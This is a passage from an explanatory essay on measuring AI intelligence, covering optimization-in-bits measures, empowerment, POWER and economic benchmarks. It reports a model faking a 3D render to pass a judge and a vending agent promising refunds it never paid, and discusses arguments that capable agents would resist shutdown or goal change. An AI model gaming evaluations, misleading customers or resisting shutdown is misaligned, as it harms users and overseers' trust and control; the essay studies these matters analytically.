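Yudkowsky gave much the same answer to a reader who compared a landscape that has a single hill with one that has many. The highest point may be an equally small target in both, so that reaching it counts for the same number of bits, but an optimizer that always moves uphill will find it on the first landscape and probably get stuck on a lower peak on the second. He said that he was measuring the size of the target, and that a landscape that is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another.

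This reply is consistent, but if bits are independent of difficulty, you can infer very little about which of two agents is more intelligent from knowing that one exerted ten million bits and the other eight. Yudkowsky added that it is more natural to talk about optimization over several problems than over one. This helps, because a program that prints zeros will fail at the song, but it makes the measure depend mostly on "cross-domain", the part for which he had no formula. When Toby asked for one worked example of an intelligence score, as opposed to an optimization score, Yudkowsky promised a reply but didn't give an example in that discussion.

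### The attempt to include utility

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines ways to correct this, in the hope of finding a universal measure of optimization like Claude Shannon's measure of information.

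One idea is to replace the share of default probability with a share of default expected utility, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. Reaching the 4 then scores 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score for the same achievement to about 1.58 bits. The researcher John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the outcome under a suitable code. On that scale, though, an action's extra bits are its extra units of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

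In August 2023 the same researchers listed the properties they wanted in a measure of optimization power. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should leave the score unchanged. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should always score more than one with lower. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of picking each.

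Yudkowsky's measure fails three of these six conditions. For instance, a tiny change in an outcome's value can make the score jump. In the example above, reaching the outcome worth 4 scores 1.58 bits if the middle outcome is worth even slightly less than 4, but only 0.58 bits if the two are worth the same.

It also ranks actions in the wrong order. Suppose an agent facing the same three outcomes can choose between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The sure 3 has an expected utility of 3, and the gamble has 2. The default gives at least 3 two-thirds of the time, so the sure 3 scores only 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 1.58 bits if it yields 4 and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.79. Even doing nothing averages 0.72 bits, because the default sometimes produces a good outcome by luck. Guaranteeing the 3 therefore scores lower than doing nothing, although it raises expected utility from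 2.33 to 3.

The researchers then proved that any measure that meets all six conditions is expected utility in another form. The averaging condition requires an action's score to be the average of some numbers attached to the outcomes. The condition on order requires those numbers to rank every possible gamble exactly as the original utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two sets of utilities that agree on every gamble can differ only in their unit and their zero. The default fixes the zero, so only the unit is left to choose. For example, you could divide the gain in expected utility over the default by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The sure 3 then scores 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. These scores are sensible but add no information beyond expected utility.

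The proof allows the unit to depend on the utilities and the default, and the researchers admitted that a clever choice of unit might still yield something interesting, though nobody has shown that it would. A reader questioned the six conditions with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. Under them, the robbery must score lower, although it is presumably harder. As in the example of Toby's song, the reader wanted the measure to reflect difficulty, but the conditions concern only how desirable the result is.

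Another option is to give up utilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that optimization is just movement up a ranking, and that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. A ranking alone doesn't determine whether a sure 3 is better than an even chance of 0 or 4, so if Yudkowsky's measure favours one, its answer can't be wrong. This may be the best defence of his original measure, but it is of limited use for measuring agents such as the one in the shop, which gambles every time it orders umbrellas.

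### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the averaging condition and keeps the other five. It defines an action's disturbance as how far the action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the default, whatever the agent's goal. The action's optimization score is the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility by at least as much. An agent that causes a large disturbance to achieve what a small one would have achieved gets credit only for the small one. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level.

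The researchers measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, here in bits, of how much two probability distributions differ. In the example, the smallest shift that raises expected utility to 3 changes the probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a disturbance of 0.14 bits.

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Garrabrant's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
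| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A sure 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure puts the three actions in the right order and isn't simply expected utility rescaled. However, it scores only actions and their probabilities, so it can't measure how much optimization a particular outcome represents. The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first, and in the order the researchers chose, certainty of the best outcome scores infinitely many bits. For the AI that wants a coin not to land heads, a 99 per cent chance of success scores 2.3 bits and a 99.9999 per cent chance about 9. That gives the AI some credit for all its precautions, but it is hard to believe that guaranteeing the result of one coin toss takes unlimited optimization power.

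### Kosoy's measure of a policy

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, measures the agent's policy instead of its results. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a policy is intelligent to the degree that any policy that does as well must be more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. In symbols:

g(π) = max over U and B of [ min K(π′) − K(U, B) ]

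K is again the length in bits of the shortest program, U is a goal in the form of a utility function, and B is a set of beliefs about the environment. To calculate g, you choose a goal and beliefs with which to interpret the policy π. You then find the simplest policy π′ that would do at least as well as π by that goal and those beliefs, and take the length of its shortest program. You subtract the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal and the beliefs. You repeat this for all possible goals and beliefs, and keep the highest result.

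The subtraction rules out trivial goals. Specifying the goal of doing exactly what a policy does takes as many bits as specifying the policy, so the difference is about zero. A rock also gets about zero, because doing nothing is a simple policy. The score is high only when a short description of an agent's goals and beliefs accounts for behaviour that no short program could match.

For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's applied to policies, with a default that gives a policy of complexity K probability 2^(−K). Legg and Hutter weighted environments the same way. Under these weights, the simplest successful policies contribute most of the total probability of success, and the negative logarithm of that total is roughly the length of the simplest one. The new default also handles Toby's first task. Ten million identical bits are extremely unlikely to come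 from picking bits at random but quite likely to come from picking a program at random. The program that prints them is about as short as the description of the task, so Kosoy's measure gives a score close to zero.

Kosoy intended the measure to fix two faults in Legg and Hutter's. Their score can change completely with the reference machine, whereas hers changes by at most a constant number of bits. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines have little effect on it, because the bits needed to specify such strange beliefs count against the agent's score. Her measure also doesn't require the goal to be a reward signal, or anyone to know the goal in advance. AIXI has an infinite score, but a policy that a computer can run never scores more than its own length, so Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

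The constant can still be large, so a difference of a few dozen bits between two agents may be meaningless. The measure also ignores how long a policy takes to run. A short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, and a score can't exceed the length of the policy, so even a perfect chess player scores low. An earlier version counted computing time and memory as well as length, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

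Another limitation of Kosoy's measure is that it requires an agent's beliefs to be simple but doesn't require them to be true. An agent that planned very well for a world quite unlike ours could score well and achieve nothing here, so the measure departs from McCarthy's criterion of achieving goals "in the world". Kosoy writes that she knows only a few basic properties of the measure. She expects that randomly generated policies will almost always score low, but hasn't proved it. Her first conjecture about when one can recover an agent's goal from its policy was false as stated, though other versions may be true.

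### What would have happened without the agent?

Each of these measures compares an agent with a default, and it is often unclear what the default should be. Yudkowsky's posts compare the result with a random selection from the possible outcomes. A 2012 summary, in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, instead describes how improbable it is that the goals would be fulfilled "if that process were not present". These defaults give very different scores in the shop example. Compared with ten coin tosses, the agent's choice of products scores 8 bits. If, without the agent, the owner's niece would have chosen the stock and done at least as well half the time, the same choice scores one bit. If the wholesaler would have sent the same ten products anyway, it scores zero.

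Using random selection as the baseline avoids the question of who would have stepped in, but it still requires specifying the set of options to select from. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of compressing the human genome by searching for a short program that reproduces it. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten barely changes the difficulty of the search. But if all programs within the limit are equally likely by default, the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program. If the possible outcomes vary continuously, you can't count them without deciding how much weight to give each region.

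It is also hard to define what would happen without the agent. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you'll arrive. To measure your friend's optimization power in bits, you need a default for comparison, such as a car that turns at random at every junction. Your actual beliefs don't give you this default, because you expect to reach the airport whichever way your friend turns, since your friend knows the way. You have to ignore your friend's competence while keeping everything else you know about the city, the roads and the car. You can do that only if you already know which part of the world is the agent, so you can't use the measure to find agents.

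Some commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought the main difficulty was choosing the default, meaning how likely each outcome would be without an optimizer. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should give more credit for the second. This works only if the default already makes tacos less likely in deserts. One commenter called constructing such a default "the entire problem", since it means working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was for. Others objected that the default depends on someone's beliefs. An observer who understood an agent completely would never be surprised by it, and so might conclude that it wasn't optimizing. To avoid this, the observer should ask how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, whether or not they believe there is one. Another suggestion was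 to use Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs but does depend on a choice of machine.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* still lists as an open question how to measure objectively whether, and how much, a system is optimizing. If two agents have the same goal and each reaches a single outcome, the one with the better outcome never scores fewer bits, whatever the default. But when results vary, as they do in any real shop, the default can determine which agent scores higher. If outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, the gamble scores 0.79 bits and the sure 3 scores 0.58. If their default probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the gamble scores 0.50 bits and the sure 3 scores 0.74.

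## Control over the environment as a measure of effectiveness

Suppose one machine's only goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples. If you score both by the number of staples they produce, the paperclip maker looks unintelligent, although it may be just as good at achieving its own goal. Any measure that sets the same goal for every agent has this problem, including Legg and Hutter's, which counts reward whether or not the agent cares about it. Yudkowsky's measure, which is expressed in bits, avoids the problem but requires knowing what the agent prefers and what would have happened by default.

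An online essay, *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, notes that the two machines both need energy and that very capable versions of both would be good at getting it, perhaps from the nuclear reactions in stars. Getting energy is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. It is also convergent, because it helps with nearly any goal. The essay proposes that "an agent is intelligent to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals". The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, much as Legg and Hutter's use of many environments does. The essay offers this as a rough definition and gives no formula.

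The main attraction of measuring control over the environment is that you can do it without knowing what an agent wants. A LessWrong article, *Instrumental convergence*, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had made it before we knew what it did, because builders with almost any purpose would want to move matter and energy efficiently.

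### Why different goals call for the same means

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued early on in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with different goals would share instrumental goals. In a talk based on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to stay on. Better algorithms would improve all its later games, so it would try to improve itself. It would resist changes to its goal, because a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it. And it would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

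The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources. His case for resources depends on mature technology, which would let an agent turn matter and energy into computers, backup systems, defences or nearly anything else. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to plan better for that planet and to guard it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had 32, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

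Bostrom also described cases where the argument fails, so an agent that gathers little knowledge, technology or resources is not necessarily making a mistake. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent with access to reliable experts may need little of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent that cares little about the future has less reason to invest in technology, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold everything within reach.

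The essay's definition also reverses the direction of Bostrom's argument, inferring an agent's intelligence from what it obtains rather than predicting what it will pursue from its intelligence. Plants and algae capture far more energy from the Sun than all of human industry uses, but we don't consider a plant more intelligent than an engineer. A defender could reply that the engineer has many ways of getting energy, while the plant has only one and would fail almost anywhere it doesn't work. That is probably right, but it brings back the problem of choosing which environments count. The essay also doesn't explain how to add up energy, money and knowledge, which have no common unit. Formal measures of control, which quantify the range of future states an agent can bring about from its current state, at least provide a single number.

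### Empowerment

Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does a chimpanzee and money does a person. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, wanted one quantity that would cover all three cases. They used empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own sensors by way of the environment. Engineers call the most information that a noisy telephone line can reliably carry its channel capacity. Empowerment is the same quantity, with actions at one end of the line and later observations at the other:

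E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I is mutual information, the average number of bits you learn about A or S′ from knowing the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over actions.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In one example, an agent on a grid can move north, east, south or west or stay where it is, and walls block its way. In the middle of an open room it can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. With walls on all four sides it can only stay where it is, which gives 0 bits.

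Unreliable actions lower the capacity. A switch that always works gives an agent one bit of control over a lamp. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, the capacity is zero. The capacity is also zero if the agent can't perceive the lamp, even if the switch always works.

Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment as a guide to behaviour on a standard problem in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole hinged on top. They had the controller maximize only empowerment, without specifying that the pole should stay up. Salge and colleagues count pole balancing among the problems that have been solved by maximizing empowerment. They also warn that a system that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a state its user wants if that state offers few options.

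Another weakness is that empowerment counts all distinguishable states alike. Suppose the shop agent gains control of a sign that can display any of a million colours. Its empowerment rises by almost 20 bits, although the colour hardly affects the business. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. An AI assistant that tried to maximize a person's empowerment could choose to give them enormous influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have, instead of the ability to achieve every one of those goals.

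### POWER

The measure in Turner, Smith and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) takes goals into account. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their formal version in capitals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to each state. For each reward function you work out the most reward that any policy could collect from the agent's present state, and then you average over reward functions:

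POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can attain when each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the reward of the step before. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

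Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. An agent that can choose among n states, all one step away, has a POWER of n/(n + 1). The trapped agent scores above zero because some goals happen to be met where it is.

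The two measures can be compared in a square room of 100 cells:

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment over one step | POWER, γ close to 0 | POWER, γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Corner of the room | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a patient agent, the corner is nearly as good as the middle, because it can walk to whichever cell it likes best and the delay barely reduces its reward. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step, the difference in their POWER approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Empowerment also becomes equal over a long enough horizon, because the agent can reach all 100 cells from either place, which gives 6.64 bits. The locked cell remains bad at any horizon.

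### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Turner and colleagues asked whether agents with different goals would usually choose to keep more control. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads permanently to state A, or right, which lets it settle permanently in either B or C. The three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 1, in an unknown order. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and A gets the 10 in only two, so going right is optimal in the other four. The exact rewards hardly matter, because whenever left is strictly best, swapping the rewards of A and B produces an assignment for which right is strictly best. Left therefore can't be strictly best in more than half of the assignments.

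Their main theorem extends this swapping argument to more complicated environments. It concerns the long-run patterns an agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or circling among several. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that neither set shares states with the other patterns worth choosing. Then, however you assign rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an extra pattern that is best for some goal, then for at least some assignments, more rearrangements favour the larger set than the smaller one.

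The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. The agent must follow a policy that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues have similar results for agents that give less weight to later rewards, but those results require symmetries that are harder to find.

If an agent can never leave shutdown but could settle in other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most rearrangements of the rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the proportion from at least half to at least three-quarters in a small environment with four states in which an agent can remain. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make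 it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

This is good support for the claim that control is useful for most goals, at least in simple worlds. But the theorem covers where an optimal agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER takes the agent off the optimal path for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a state can have higher POWER because it greatly benefits a minority of them.

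### From the position to the agent

Empowerment and POWER both measure the position an agent is in, but they do not measure how well the agent uses it. Suppose the shop agent has £500,000 and a delivery van, and someone replaces its software with a program that picks at random from the same list of actions. The shop will soon be in trouble, but at the moment of the switch the agent's empowerment and POWER are unchanged. Klyubin and colleagues compare their method to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment. POWER is calculated using the best possible policy for every goal, whether or not the agent could find it.

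One way to measure the agent is to replace the best possible policy with the agent's own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind that Heitzig had developed with a co-author, Potham, to assess how much power people have. For each goal on a list, you estimate the probability C that the agent would achieve it if it were pursuing it. You then combine the results:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

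The sum runs over the goals g, and the exponent ζ, which is at least 1, sets how heavily the score penalizes unreliable success. The agent in the middle of the room has the five cells within reach as its possible goals, and its empowerment is 2.32 bits however it chooses its moves. If it always reaches its goal, its score is also 2.32. If it moves at random, it reaches each goal a fifth of the time, and its score is 0 when ζ is 1 and −2.32 when ζ is 2.

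An agent can act differently for different goals and still achieve none of them. Suppose someone rewires its controls so that every attempt takes it to the wrong cell, and it never adapts. An observer who knew about the rewiring could still infer the agent's goal perfectly from its movements, but the agent would never reach it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that reliable success requires a certain minimum of empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees success. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures of success and empowerment were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both only about half the time.

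This measure requires an evaluator to give an agent different goals. That is easy with a language model that follows instructions, but a machine built to make paperclips may be unable to pursue anything else. In reply to a commenter's alternative definition, the essay's author asked whether such a machine could be said to be able to reach a world with few paperclips. The author thought it might if its goal was a separate module, since the rest of the machine could then steer towards other outcomes.

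Where the goal can't be separated, an evaluator can leave it unchanged and measure how much control the agent gains. The evaluator would start several agents from the same position, let each pursue its own goal, and compare their average POWER or empowerment some time later. This is probably the most faithful way to make the essay's definition exact. Without a common starting point, the comparison would mostly reflect what each agent was given, as with the two shops that had different bank balances.

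### Agents that the definition misjudges

The essay gives the example of an agent whose goal is to die as soon as possible, which would gather nothing, however clever it was. A very impatient agent would neglect energy in favour of quick results. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goals of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. The essay accepts that such agents count as less intelligent and concludes that intelligence can vary with an agent's final goal. Too much patience could also lower an agent's intelligence, for instance if it devoted much of its resources to unlikely schemes to prevent the heat death of the universe.

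Measuring effectiveness by control over the environment can give a low score to an agent that achieves its goal. Suppose a shop's owner tells the agent running it to close the business by Friday. The agent sells the stock at good prices, pays the suppliers, transfers the remaining money to the owner and hands back the keys. It has done its job well, but it scores badly because it no longer controls anything. It loses points because of its goal, just as an agent whose goal was to make paperclips would if it were judged by how many staples it made. Testing the agent on a list of goals avoids this, because closing the shop would be only one of them and the agent would be scored on how well it achieved each.

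One commenter on the essay objected that Omohundro's drives arise only when an agent acts repeatedly in the same world, whereas an agent can show intelligence in a single-step task. On this view, one might prove that certain intelligent agents tend to gain control, but that tendency shouldn't be part of the definition of intelligence. The reply was that tasks with many steps, such as inventing a new technology, matter more. That may be true, but it only narrows the definition to those tasks. An agent that answers one mathematics question and then stops has gained no control, whether its answer was right or wrong, so a measure of control gained can't separate good agents from bad ones at such tasks, though a list of questions could.

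Other agents could gain a lot of control but don't try, perhaps because their designers trained them not to or because they already have everything they need. Omohundro allowed for such cases when he said that something might counteract the drives. The natural fix is to apply the conditional definition of capability and ask how much control the agent would gain if it tried. For example, an evaluator could put the agent in a simulated economy and tell it to accumulate as much as possible. The measure then loses part of its original appeal, because the evaluator is setting the goal again, but agents that hold back are no longer scored as unintelligent.

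### From most goals to actual agents

Bostrom later argued that instrumental convergence gives us reason to think that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence, but some philosophers doubt how much follows from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, asking what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. Gallow finds that such an agent does have biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving its own desires, which Bostrom had predicted. Neither is a bias towards gathering energy or money as such. An agent can leave less to chance by taking a modest certain result over a large uncertain one, and it would then score lower on a measure based on accumulated resources.

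The theorem of Turner and colleagues also does not directly predict how real systems will behave. When they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They acknowledge that some reward functions are much more likely than others, since designers try to choose good ones. They also note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

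These gaps matter a great deal for predicting what an AI system will do, but less for measuring effectiveness. A measure of effectiveness requires control to be useful for many goals, but it doesn't require any particular agent to seek control. It still has to specify which goals to average over, and that choice can decide the result. For example, if the goals reward only being in the locked cell, that cell has the highest POWER in the building.

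Treating all states alike makes the result depend on how someone has divided the world into states, so the measure isn't neutral. If you describe one cell of the room as ten separate states, according to where in it the agent stands, goals located in that cell count ten times as much. Legg and Hutter had much the same problem with the reference machine. An evaluator interested in our world would do better to weight goals by how much people care about achieving them, and market prices are one ready-made, if imperfect, set of weights.

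## Economic production as a measure of effectiveness

Market prices reflect how much people will pay to have their goals met, so one way to judge an agent is by the value of what it produces. Economists and AI companies measure production by the tasks an agent completes, the money it earns or the human work it replaces.

Assessing the shop agent in this way requires little more than its accounts. The assessor doesn't have to decide whether the agent has beliefs, work out what it prefers, or calculate how the shop would have done with randomly chosen stock. Prices also put different kinds of results on one scale, which measures of control could not do for energy, money and knowledge. A customer who pays £12 for an umbrella and £3 for a sandwich has already compared the two, and has a good reason to check the goods.

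Prices are flawed weights for goals. They give more weight to a rich person's wishes than a poor person's, and they leave out unpaid work such as bringing up one's own children. They also count money gained by fraud as earnings unless someone subtracts the victims' losses. Production also measures how well an agent serves its customers, whose goals may differ from its own, so it can misjudge the agent, just as counting staples would misjudge an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. It is therefore safest to treat production as evidence of capability, meaning what an agent would produce if it tried.

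### Definitions of AGI based on production

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and the answers will differ because an hour of surgery costs more than an hour of cleaning. The charter doesn't specify which humans to compare with, or whether physical work counts, in which case software would also need robots. The definition also seems to matter less to OpenAI than it did, since the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

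In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would instead verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so.

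Profit is a poor guide to what a system can do because it also depends on competition. A company with a mediocre product and no competitors can make far more than one with a brilliant product and many competitors.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a smaller test in MIT Technology Review in July 2023. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing with little human help.

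This test covers much more of ordinary working life than an exam does, but a single pass could be luck, like the shop agent's profit on umbrellas in a wet June. An agent that staked everything on one fair bet at these odds would pass one time in ten. An examiner would have to repeat the test many times and count the failures, each of which could cost up to $100,000, and copies of the agent might compete for the same customers.

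### Tests on professional work

A cheaper approach is to test models on realistic work tasks outside the market. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, models attempt 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the results are deliverables such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field ranks two unlabelled versions, one from the model and one from a human professional.

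In OpenAI's first round of tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of these comparisons. By December 2025 the figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.9 per cent, which *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines with sample tasks. The late-2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* are Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against one another and don't show how often any of them would beat a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of the time, so the three models are practically level.

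The Remote Labor Index uses 240 whole freelance projects that clients commissioned in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the human work behind them at over 6,000 hours, worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether it meets the standard a paying client would expect. Scale Labs, which runs the grading, reports 94.4 per cent agreement among them. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

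AI agents are improving quickly on the index but are still far from replacing freelancers. The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out in 2025. In the newest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passes 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 passes 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 passes 6.3 per cent.

GPT-5.2, which beat or matched professionals on 70.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons, passed only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains this gap better than the length of the projects does. Much of the work in the index requires an agent to operate graphical software for design, video or 3D modelling, which agents still do badly. The projects also take people days instead of hours, but within the index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer.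 Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also notes that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, which limits their realism. A real accountant often has to find out what the client wants and which files are missing.

Judging this work was also harder than the argument from observability suggests. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and submit realistic pictures of it. It built a crude model and made the attractive picture separately with an image generator, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Accounts are easy to read, but they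 are a reliable measure of the work only if someone competent has inspected it first.

The automation rate doesn't account for cost, so it isn't enough to determine whether hiring the agent would make economic sense. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average human fee, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable results. The true cost is probably lower, because many runs finish under budget. A fair comparison would also use the human fees for the projects the agent completed, rather than the average fee.

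Epoch AI has tried an even more direct test on its own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they expect of colleagues. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. A partial score like 65 per cent is hard to turn into an amount of production, because a chart with the right design and the wrong numbers might earn half the marks and still be unpublishable.

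### Agents that run a shop

Running a business tests whether an agent can deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, such as last month's unsold stock, which separate tasks don't. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, emails suppliers and sets prices, and its score is its net worth at the end. In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, against about $840 for the one human who tried. Even the best models failed in some runs. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that the business had collapsed and stop selling.

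Andon Labs later released a version that simulates a year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes promised refunds it never paid, which raised its score. Anyone who measures effectiveness by money earned has to accept that result or add rules about how the agent may earn money.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested the idea with real goods. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It was good at finding suppliers, but it let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. In a second phase later that year, newer models mostly stopped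 losing money. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. For instance, the agent now had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The early losses may exaggerate how badly the model would have done with ordinary customers, because office workers who enjoy tricking an AI are unusual ones.

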